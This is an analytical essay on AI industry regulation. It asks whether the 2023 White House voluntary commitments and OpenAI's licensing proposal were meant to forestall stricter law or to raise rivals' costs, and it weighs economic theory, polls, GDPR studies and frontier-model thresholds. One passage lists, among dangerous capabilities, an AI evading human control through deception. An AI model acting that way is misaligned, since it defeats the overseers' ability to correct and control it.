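The researchers recruited activists from two sources. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, invited a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers to take the survey, and 2,374 of them completed it in late 2013. The researchers also co-sponsored an online petition on climate change and later emailed 10,710 of the people who had signed it, of whom 1,722 clicked through. Both groups were presumably harder to satisfy than ordinary voters.

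Even so, fairly modest pledges made all three groups less inclined to want the stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part. Wide membership therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the tactic may still work without it.

These hypothetical questions encouraged people to assume that the companies would keep their word. Only the question about cars measured the pledge and the law on the same scale. The other five compared a ban with a different kind of step, such as labelling genetically modified food or training farmers to use an insecticide safely, so people had to judge for themselves how much of the problem the step would solve, as readers of the White House commitments did in 2023.

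Corporate action can also raise support for legislation rather than reduce it. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found this in two studies of how people respond when companies announce politically contested practices, such as switching to cage-free eggs, though the effect differed with people's politics. People might decide that the companies had dealt with the problem, or they might notice the problem for the first time and want a law.

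The two findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler were interested in laws that would make all companies adopt practices that some already followed, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the pledge. Perhaps a pledge makes it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass a stricter one. For AI, that would mean more support for compulsory red-teaming and less for a licence the government could withdraw.

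Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind on AI pledges. The closest study is probably *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which respondents in seven countries judged hypothetical rules that differed in several features. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, although Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms. The study measured existing preferences, so it provides little evidence on whether a pledge would change them. A pledge might reduce demand for law by raising trust in AI, since a survey reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people who trust AI more may be less keen on government intervention.

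American polls give little sign that this happened. On the day of the White House meeting in May 2023, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project reported in *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) that surveyed voters trusted Congress over technology companies to set safeguards by two to one. In August, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and that 56% wanted a federal agency to do it, with 14% against.

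Poll results here depend heavily on wording. A contributor to The Hill cited a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 62% wanted the industry to take the lead instead of lawmakers. But voters still distrusted voluntary measures three years later. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from AIPI, the think tank behind the Axios poll, found that they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

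### What law was in prospect in July 2023?

Congress had little stricter law under way for the pledges to head off. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had said he would introduce legislation, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, and he had published a framework for it. But the law firm Morrison Foerster told its clients in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that American legislators were still gathering information and "not close to enacting a national AI law". Emily Bender told Tech Brew she suspected the White House had turned to pledges because a split Congress left it few other options.

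Other authorities were further along. The White House announced on the day of the signing that it was preparing an executive order. Two federal offices had asked for public comment on how to govern AI, and the FTC was working on rules and enforcement, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out. China had just released rules for generative AI. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a general law on AI that was by far the most advanced of the strict proposals that would affect American companies.

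Prospects for a licensing law improved a little in Congress after the companies signed. By 12 September, seven weeks after the pledges, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had released a framework for a law that included licensing. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the signers, told their subcommittee that the framework was "a strong and positive step", according to Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

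### Were the pledges supposed to come before a law or replace it?

Microsoft gave the clearest support for regulation. It added several promises of its own to the eight joint commitments, including one to support a licensing regime for highly capable models (Microsoft 2023). In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft said the joint commitments "create a foundation" for keeping AI's promise ahead of its risks. OpenAI presented the joint commitments as a contribution to the debate on new laws.

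Google and Meta were vaguer. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the commitments would support the work of the G7, the OECD and national governments. Meta's Nick Clegg called them an important first step and "a model for other governments to follow", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Clegg may have meant that other governments should also begin with pledges, or that they should go no further than pledges.

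None of these companies said that the pledges should replace a law, but a company that hoped they would had good reason not to say so, especially when appearing beside a president who wanted legislation. Biden said that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", as the law firm Mintz reported in *The White House's Voluntary Framework* (2023). The pledges lapse once similar regulations take effect, but that clause doesn't settle whether the companies hoped to avoid a law either.

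Microsoft's support for licensing is better evidence that the pledges were not meant to head off stricter law, although voicing support is easy. In the model, companies benefit when campaigning for a law is hard. Altman and Smith made campaigning for licensing easier, because its supporters could now quote the companies that would need the licences. It would be odd for a company to sign a pledge to discourage calls for licensing and then recommend licensing to the Senate.

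The companies may, however, have been trying to head off a different law. Neither the pledges nor the licence Altman proposed would have done much about copyright, lawsuits or products already on sale. A company could sincerely welcome a licence for its next model and still hope that the discussion would not lead to rules for its current ones. This version of the theory fits what the companies said better than the simpler one does, but it is harder to test, because almost any pledge leaves something out.

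Most of the law firms that wrote to clients about the pledges expected them to lead to law. Pillsbury described them as a guide for the industry until Congress legislated. A client note republished by Mondaq as *Seven Major US Tech Organizations Voluntarily Commit to AI Safeguards* warned organisations to expect measures that would go further. Orzechowski, Wray and Shao, in *Biden administration secures commitment*, thought the pledges were probably not directly enforceable, but that signing them showed the companies were willing to take part in making AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) described the commitments as part of a worldwide effort that included legislation.

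Morrison Foerster saw two possibilities. Future rules might follow the pledges, which would give the industry regulation it could support. Or the pledges might "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would be less inclined to rush "if private actors are falling in line on their own". The second possibility uses the same mechanism as the economic model, with Congress in place of the public. Law firms sell advice on new rules and have a reason to tell clients that more are coming, so the majority view should get somewhat less weight. The firms were also guessing at the pledges' effects, which doesn't show whether the companies signed in order to forestall regulation.

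### Did enough companies join?

If a pledge works best when the whole industry joins, the July list was a good one, much closer to the scenario in which all companies join than to the one in which half do. It included most of the companies able to train a frontier model, and nearly all of those that Altman's licence would have covered first. Tech Brew noticed that IBM and Nvidia were missing, but neither was a leading developer of general-purpose chatbots, and both signed in September. A company that wanted the public to think the industry was handling the problem could have been satisfied with this membership.

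The White House helped bring about this wide membership, though, since it convened both groups. The September signers included Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sold software to businesses and governments. They lengthened the list without adding many developers of frontier models. The government wanted wide membership for its own reasons, and a company worried about reckless rivals would want it too. The theory of pre-emption requires near-complete membership, but that membership is weak evidence of why any particular company signed.

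The pledges failed to satisfy the people who might press for stricter law. Paul Scharre of CNAS called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech applauded the White House for bringing the companies together, in *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), but Common Dreams reported the same day that advocacy groups were pressing Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledge was "toothless". Schumer said he would build on the pledges with legislation. Activists and officials in Malhotra's experiments became less demanding when they heard of a pledge, but there is little sign that the 2023 pledges had this effect.

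### If Congress was unlikely to act, what was there to head off?

Under the model, companies that care only about avoiding a law should pledge nothing when that law is very unlikely. Morrison Foerster's reading of Congress suggests that the United States was close to that point. Seven companies still pledged, which is a serious objection to the theory. Either they saw a greater threat of legislation than the lawyers did, or they had another reason to pledge.

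The companies may well have seen a bigger threat. The talks began in May, when senators of both parties were openly discussing an agency for AI, and nobody knew how long their interest would last. The pledges also required little of the companies, and even a small chance of a burdensome law can justify a small pledge. The model does predict weaker pledges where campaigners find it harder to organise, but one would also expect weak pledges from a company that wanted good publicity without committing to much.

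The companies may instead have been thinking of the executive order. The White House was writing it while negotiating the pledges, and a company might have hoped that cooperating would lead to a milder order. Cooperation did not prevent the order, which required developers of the largest new models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Part of the first pledge thus became an obligation, which makes the pledge look more like a draft of the rule than a substitute for it. The order might have been stricter if the companies had refused to sign, but a president could hardly have created a full licensing system without Congress.

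The pledges are less likely to have been meant to head off state laws. A voluntary commitment cannot pre-empt state law, so every state remained free to pass its own. The pledges might have made state legislators feel less need to act, but California's legislature still passed a bill on frontier models in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

This explanation fits better in Europe, where the AI Act was on its way to adoption and the companies could not avoid it without giving up a large market. Brandie Nonnecke pointed out in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that the Act would impose legal requirements to pursue the same goals as the White House commitments. Anyone who disliked the Act could point to the American pledges as an alternative.

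Immediately after the pledges were announced, a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, urged the administration to encourage the EU to follow its lead and "avoid heavy-handed regulations" such as the Act (*Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US*, 2023). The think tank was openly arguing for voluntary commitments as a way to head off stricter law, but it was not a signatory. Among the signatories, Clegg's remark about a model for other governments comes closest to this argument, but it is ambiguous. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, with obligations for general-purpose models.

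The pledges could have delayed a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents an economic model of activism and regulation, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. An analyst named Hammond told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the White House commitments would at best buy "the industry and lawmakers time" to agree on which rules needed the force of law.

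Congress was slow to act, but the split that Bender mentioned could explain that even if the pledges had no effect. Better evidence that the pledges delayed legislation would be a lawmaker who dropped or weakened a bill and cited them as the reason. In the summer of 2023, Schumer, Blumenthal and Hawley were all working toward legislation.

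## Would licensing have raised rivals' costs?

A company that only wanted to avoid strict law had little reason to ask for licensing. But a company might have asked for it if licensing would hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists have written about this motive for decades, and *ShackledAI*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, applied their work to OpenAI on the day Altman testified.

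### Stigler's theory of regulation

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This contradicted the common view at the time that governments regulated industries to protect the public.

A government can compel people, which even the largest company cannot do. Stigler thought an industry might want it to use this power in four ways: to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies attract newcomers, who then take a share of the money, and keeping newcomers out avoids that problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell for decades, even though the freight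 they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

Stigler also showed how an industry could use the law against a substitute. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A licence for building powerful AI models would control entry, while a restriction on open-weight models would be closer to the truck limits, since those models are a substitute for the ones OpenAI and Google sell access to.

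But Stigler did not think industries got everything they wanted. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and legislators tend to look after them. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Senators writing an AI law might have favoured small developers in the same way.

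Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never mentions "regulatory capture", though people now cite it for the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses, and its main example is the line about regulation "as a rule". The theory is a good reason to check whether a rule would benefit the companies that ask for it, but it can't show that a particular rule would.

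### When does a company gain from a rule that costs it money?

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less at any given price, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm profits if, at its original output, the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the firm can also change how much it sells.

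Suppose a leader sells 10 million subscriptions and five rivals sell 2 million each. A new rule adds $1 to the leader's cost per subscription and $5 to its rivals'. If the price rises by $3, the leader gains $2 on each subscription, or $20 million in all. The rivals lose $2 on each subscription they still sell, and customers pay $3 more per subscription.

The price rises by less than the rivals' costs because some customers stop buying. Salop and Scheffman's condition implies that, if the leader keeps its sales constant,

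price rise = rise in rivals' unit cost ÷ (1 + e ÷ (1 − s))

where s is the leader's share of the market, and e is how strongly customers respond to the price divided by how strongly the rivals' output does. In the example s is one half and e is one third, so the price rise is 5 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 3.

| Invented case | Rivals' cost rises by | Leader's cost rises by | Price rises by | Leader gains per unit |
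|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Customers respond three times as strongly | 5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| The leader has 90% of the market | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The rule costs everyone the same | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| The rule costs only the leader | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The theory that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to hold back Google is hard to support, because Google could afford to comply about as easily as OpenAI could, and a rule that costs both the same is likely to leave both worse off. Salop and Scheffman found that a rule that costs every firm the same can still raise the industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter, customers have few alternatives, and the cost of each extra unit rises by more than the average cost. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to gain at the expense of developers who would find a licence much harder to get.

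A company that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never get it back, whereas one that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm. They also cited an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs less for the dominant firms than for their smaller competitors, because the dominant firms used more machinery and less labour.

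Fixed costs have a similar effect. If a licence costs every developer the same 10 million a year, the leader in the example pays 1 per subscription and each rival pays 5. But a fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the rivals have no immediate reason to raise their prices. The leader benefits only once some rivals leave the market or potential newcomers stay away.

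The economist Sam Peltzman gave two examples of rules with high fixed costs, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can more easily afford. Peltzman also thought the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, led many smaller banks to leave the market. He acknowledged that such rules might still do more good than harm.

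In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, written the day after the Senate hearing, the economist Joshua Gans suggested another way a licence could help OpenAI. He pointed out that a start-up with a successful model would have to go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. Since the process would be slow and risky, the buyer could probably buy the start-up cheaply. Gans saw the same pattern in medicine, where regulation gives large drug companies a strong position in dealing with biotechnology start-ups. He would have preferred developers to register and then pay for any harm they caused.

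Knowledge Problem argued that OpenAI could still want a larger share of the market, even though a non-profit controlled it and its chief executive had no equity in it. OpenAI would then have an incentive to recommend tests it was already doing.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones. Instead, some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of those regulations. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by comparing it to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors have to close. The two groups do not need to cooperate, and the Baptists give politicians a respectable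 reason for the law.

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied this idea to AI in a June 2023 essay (a16z). He used Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, as his example instead of Sunday closing. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported the next month, he described the Baptists as people who truly believed alcohol was ruining the country and the bootleggers as organised criminals who could get rich from a ban. In his analogy, the AI Baptists sincerely feared that AI would kill everyone, while the bootleggers included technology executives who "stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*).

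Andreessen thought that the bootleggers usually win. His example was Dodd-Frank, which its supporters promoted as a way to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks were now much larger.

Andreessen also counted people who study AI risks for a living as bootleggers, since they are "paid to be doomers". This stretches the idea too far, because anyone who works on a danger benefits when others take it seriously, including cancer researchers and fire inspectors. By the same standard, he was a bootlegger for the other side, because his firm invested in start-ups that a licensing law might have held back.

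Even if OpenAI would have profited from a licence, the risk from AI could still have been real. Sunday closing laws might reduce drinking even though they enrich bootleggers, and drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market even though they favour large companies. Andreessen partly accepted this, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right" and that people should judge both groups' arguments on their merits. He then argued that AI would not kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. If he was wrong about that, the profits AI companies made from licensing would be a fairly small objection to a law that worked.

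### The accusations by Ng, LeCun and others

Open-source developers publish their software for others to use and modify, which in AI often means releasing a model's weights. Stability AI, known for an openly released image generator, sent the Senate a paper on the importance of open models before Altman spoke at the May hearing (mentioned in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*). Fortune (2023) reported that in September the investor Bill Gurley accused the leading companies of spreading a negative message about open source "because they know it's their biggest threat".

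Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, made a similar accusation in October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The next month, in a letter to his readers titled *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) added that exaggerating the risks helped legislators justify rules that would hamper open source. He objected in particular to the draft EU AI Act's reporting requirements for companies that developed foundation models, because the requirements would also apply to organisations planning to release their code. Like IBM, he wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, such as in medical devices, rather than the underlying models.

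On 29 October, three days before the UK summit, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (Futurism). He told other scientists who had warned about AI that they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. If such a ban passed, he expected a few companies in China and on the American West Coast to control "people's entire digital diet", as DailyAI quoted him. He also blamed the companies' behaviour on a "superiority complex" that made them believe only they could develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. People with that belief might ask for licences sincerely, rather than to hold back rivals.

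These accusations were mostly arguments from incentives. Gurley, Ng and LeCun explained why the leading companies would benefit from restrictions on open source, but that isn't direct evidence of what the companies intended. Meta, LeCun's employer, also had an incentive to oppose such restrictions because it was giving away its Llama models.

There is some better evidence that OpenAI's leaders considered competition when they decided what to publish. Earlier in 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the company had been wrong to share its work openly. He expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise, because powerful models could do great harm. But in a remark Fortune quoted, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever was talking about OpenAI's own secrets, not a law for everyone else. Still, the company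 plainly had both reasons, and by his account competition weighed more at the time.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) restates the accusation more generally. A badly designed restriction on technology tends to give large benefits to a few companies and impose small costs on everybody else, so the companies organise and the public does not. Dickinson therefore expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant for them. In 2023, however, those companies wanted different rules. Meta stood to lose from any restriction on open-weight models, and it had as much money for lobbying as almost anyone.

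### The "no moat" memo

On 4 May, the day the four chief executives met Harris at the White House, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google employee under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau and reported that Google employees had shared the memo thousands of times.

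Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open source was "quietly eating our lunch". In early March someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for researchers. Within weeks outsiders were improving the model very cheaply through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. A team from several universities trained one improved version, Vicuna, for $300. In a test by Berkeley researchers, people preferred another version, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a free alternative was just as good.

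If Google's and OpenAI's leaders agreed with Sernau, they had a strong commercial reason to want restrictions on open models. Gans made the connection in May, writing that a licence looked like a good way to dig a moat and fill it "with crocodiles". But Sernau never proposed regulation. He wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish the weights of some of its small models, which is nearly the opposite of what the accusers thought Google was doing. SemiAnalysis also warned that the memo was one employee's opinion and that its own staff disagreed with it. The memo is therefore good evidence that people inside Google worried about open models, but it is weak evidence of why any company supported licensing. It is also unlikely to have given OpenAI the idea, because Altman told the Senate twelve days after SemiAnalysis published the memo that OpenAI had already been calling for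 licences.

### Would a threshold have spared small developers?

Altman answered the concern that licensing would burden smaller rivals by pointing to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed exempting smaller companies and open-source projects. OpenAI proposed this exemption on its own initiative, whereas a company that wanted to burden small competitors would be expected to resist one.

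Few small companies could have trained a frontier model even without licensing. Two critics writing for Econlib complained that the cost of capital already made it difficult to enter the market and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". But if the price of chips already keeps out nearly everyone, a licence would exclude few others, and OpenAI would gain little from it.

The threshold would matter most to well-funded newcomers that were about to catch up, because a start-up could grow for years without a licence and then need one at about the time it became a serious competitor. Gans's objection would still apply if the exemption protected only companies too small to threaten OpenAI.

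Supporters of the proposal could also reply that the company proposing it would bear the heaviest burden. OpenAI might have been the first company to take a model, GPT-4's successor, through an untried process at a new agency, while its rivals learned from its mistakes. A delay of several months could hurt a leading company more than the fees, because others would use the time to catch up.

If GPT-4 counted as already shown to be safe under Altman's June answers, another company could perhaps have matched it without a licence, while OpenAI would have needed one for its next model. Licensing would then have raised costs for the leader but not for its followers. Followers would have lost this advantage if the agency required each developer to prove its own model safe, which Altman's wording does not rule out.

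Some critics thought the proposal would do too little. The blog Jabberwocking complained that it left everything OpenAI was selling "entirely unregulated" and amounted to no effective regulation. If so, the licence would not have burdened OpenAI's existing competitors either. OpenAI may still have wanted to build up its business without a licence and make later competitors get one, but that would work only if the threshold stayed low enough to cover them.

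### Why a size limit might not protect open-weight developers

An open-weight developer could suffer from a licensing law even if its own models were far below the threshold. Vicuna cost $300 to train because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Under a licensing law, an agency could refuse to let Meta release a larger model because users could strip out its safeguards, as they did with Llama 2 within a day. Developers who had planned to build on that model would then be unable to use it, even though they didn't need a licence themselves.

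Revoking a licence can withdraw a model from use only if the developer still controls it. OpenAI could stop serving a model from its own computers if an agency told it to, but Meta could not recall the copies that people had downloaded. An agency would therefore probably demand more proof of safety from Meta before a release. It might also impose duties that Meta could not carry out, such as watching for misuse or repairing a flaw in every copy. In the terms of the invented example, the rule might cost OpenAI 1 and stop an open-weight competitor altogether.

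A capability threshold would also be hard to apply to models that people modify after release. Sernau pointed out that people can stack one cheap improvement on another, so a model released below the threshold might cross it later, after strangers had improved it. Either the developer would have to predict what those strangers could do, or the agency would have to pursue thousands of hobbyists. Altman had also told the senators that small developers would still have to follow some rules.

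A stricter rule for open-weight models could still be fair. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is good reason for caution, because nobody can recall its weights once they are released. The same rule could be a sensible precaution and also benefit OpenAI. A regulator could reduce that benefit by restricting only models that testing has shown to pose specific dangers and leaving other open releases alone.

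By 2026 OpenAI was saying that America needed both open and closed models and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents. This fits the exemption it proposed in 2023, but open-weight models also had many more users and defenders by 2026, so opposing them would have offended more people.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law?

Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody could measure its effect on competition. The closest evidence probably comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018 and applied to small companies as well as large ones.

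Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained in relative share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators watched most closely.

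GDPR seems to have hurt newcomers too. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store to estimate that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

These results make it plausible that a costly rule for AI would help large companies even if nobody designed it to. But the GDPR had no threshold like the one Altman proposed, and most of the small firms it burdened would have been exempt from his licence. The GDPR also regulates how companies handle data from day to day, while a licence would make a developer wait for permission. Peltzman's example of drug approval is closer in that respect, although drug companies had established methods of testing and AI companies did not.

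The GDPR is even weaker evidence about motives. American technology companies lobbied against much of the law while the EU was drafting it, yet Google gained market share from it. Since a company can benefit from a rule it never wanted, proof that licensing would have helped OpenAI would not show that this was why OpenAI asked for it.

### Why the theory does not fit the White House pledges

This explanation fits the White House commitments poorly, whatever its merits for licensing, because the commitments imposed duties only on the companies that signed. A competitor that stayed out had no new costs, so it had no reason to raise its prices. This is the last case in the table, where the leader pays 1 and gets nothing back. Seven companies signed, so several leading rivals bore the burden too, but that only brings the situation closer to the case in which everyone pays the same and the leader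 still loses.

The pledges did little to hold back open-weight models either. Meta could sign without changing how it released Llama, and Stability AI joined in September. If the other companies had hoped to use the pledges against open source, they agreed to a text that was nearly useless for that.

A pledge could have raised outsiders' costs indirectly if customers came to expect the same of every developer. Salop and Scheffman described a similar effect in advertising, where an efficient advertiser spends more and its less efficient rivals have to match it. Companies buying AI might have refused to deal with a developer that had not hired outside experts to attack its models, which a start-up would have found harder to afford than Google. Congress could also have copied the pledges into a law that applied to everyone. The signatories could not count on customers or Congress to do this,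 so a company that wanted to burden its competitors would have done better to push for licensing.

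## What did companies gain by helping to define frontier AI and the rules for it?

The burden of a licensing law would have depended on its threshold, which Altman left open when he spoke to the Senate. Over the next few months, people at AI companies helped write several definitions of a frontier model. A company with a say in the definition could try to keep its existing products outside the rules, or to limit the required tests to those it already ran. It might also learn early what the law would require, which could help it without hurting anyone else.

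### Definitions of a frontier model in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published in July, gave the most detailed definition. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (OpenAI), Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho (Google DeepMind), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), and Sara Hooker (Cohere For AI). Hadfield also worked at the University of Toronto. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and none listed Meta or Anthropic. According to a note in the paper, an author's employer did not necessarily endorse it.

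"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as very advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning ones that would put public safety at severe risk. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, producing very persuasive personalised disinformation, and evading human control through deception. Because of the word "could", a developer would have duties before anyone knew what its model was able to do. The paper took the view that no general-purpose model had such capabilities yet, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

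"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too vague for a law and offered several ways to make it precise. One was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations, which it estimated would cost about $100 million. Another was to cover only models more capable than those already known to be safe, which is close to what Altman had told senators in June. Four OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so the overlap is not surprising.

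President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the first method. Companies had to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. The order also described dangers much like those in the white paper, though it left out disinformation. Its drafters may have taken the 10²⁶ threshold from the paper, but they could easily have arrived at it themselves, since it was the next power of ten above outside estimates of GPT-4's training, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

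| Definition | What made a model count | General-purpose models on the market that it covered | Whom it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July | More powerful than any released model | None | Companies that signed |
| White House, September | More powerful than the signer's own best model | None | Companies that signed |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | More capable than the most advanced existing models, and able to do many kinds of task | None | Members, who had to develop and deploy such models |
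| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | A foundation model that could be severely dangerous | Probably none | Any developer, if a government adopted it |
| Executive order, October | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | None known | Any developer under American jurisdiction |

None of these definitions covered a general-purpose model the companies were already selling. Like Altman's licence, they suited both companies with products to protect and people who worried mainly about later models. In its commentary on the White House pledges, CNAS (2023) pointed out that they also missed narrower systems, and said those needed regulation too. It cited the white paper in support of covering frontier models, but this endorsement was not quite independent because Tim Fist contributed to both documents.

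On one reading, the July pledges did not cover a follower's model that only matched the leader's. A fixed computing threshold would cover any model trained with enough computing power, including a follower's. A leader that wanted to burden its followers should therefore have preferred a fixed threshold, but in July the leaders signed pledges without one.

One proposal in the white paper would have been harder on open-weight developers. Outsiders can keep training a released model until it crosses the threshold, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold's computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest version of Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Even the lower cutoff would not have covered it, but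 that cutoff would have covered a successor trained with ten times as much computing power. The executive order did not include this proposal.

The Forum's definition also determined who could join. Besides building frontier models, a member had to show a "strong commitment" to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The founders did not say how they would measure commitment, so they kept much discretion over whom to admit. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House pledges five days earlier but, as Ee and O'Brien noted, did not belong to the Forum. Its members planned to build a public library of tests and to work with governments, which gave them an early chance to influence the tests that a regulator might later require.

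### The frontier tier in California and Europe

California put the figure of 10²⁶ into law with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law made California the first American state to directly regulate developers of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50's summary. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

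Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into something the public can check and enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so they were already largely doing what the law required. A rival without one had more work to do. But the companies did not achieve this alone. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was meant to carry out the recommendations of a working group the governor had convened after vetoing a stricter bill.

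The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting how the model works. European lawmakers accepted that the largest models needed their own tier, but if the outside estimates are right, they set the threshold low enough to include GPT-4, which was already on sale.

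### Why would a company want rules early?

Suppose a company can spend $100 million to train a model that would earn $150 million. If it sees a 40% chance that a new law will block the release, its expected earnings fall to $90 million and the model is no longer worth training. A law that definitely allows the release but adds $20 million in costs would leave a profit of $30 million, so the company would be better off with that law than with the uncertainty. If it expected no law, it would have nothing to gain from asking for one.

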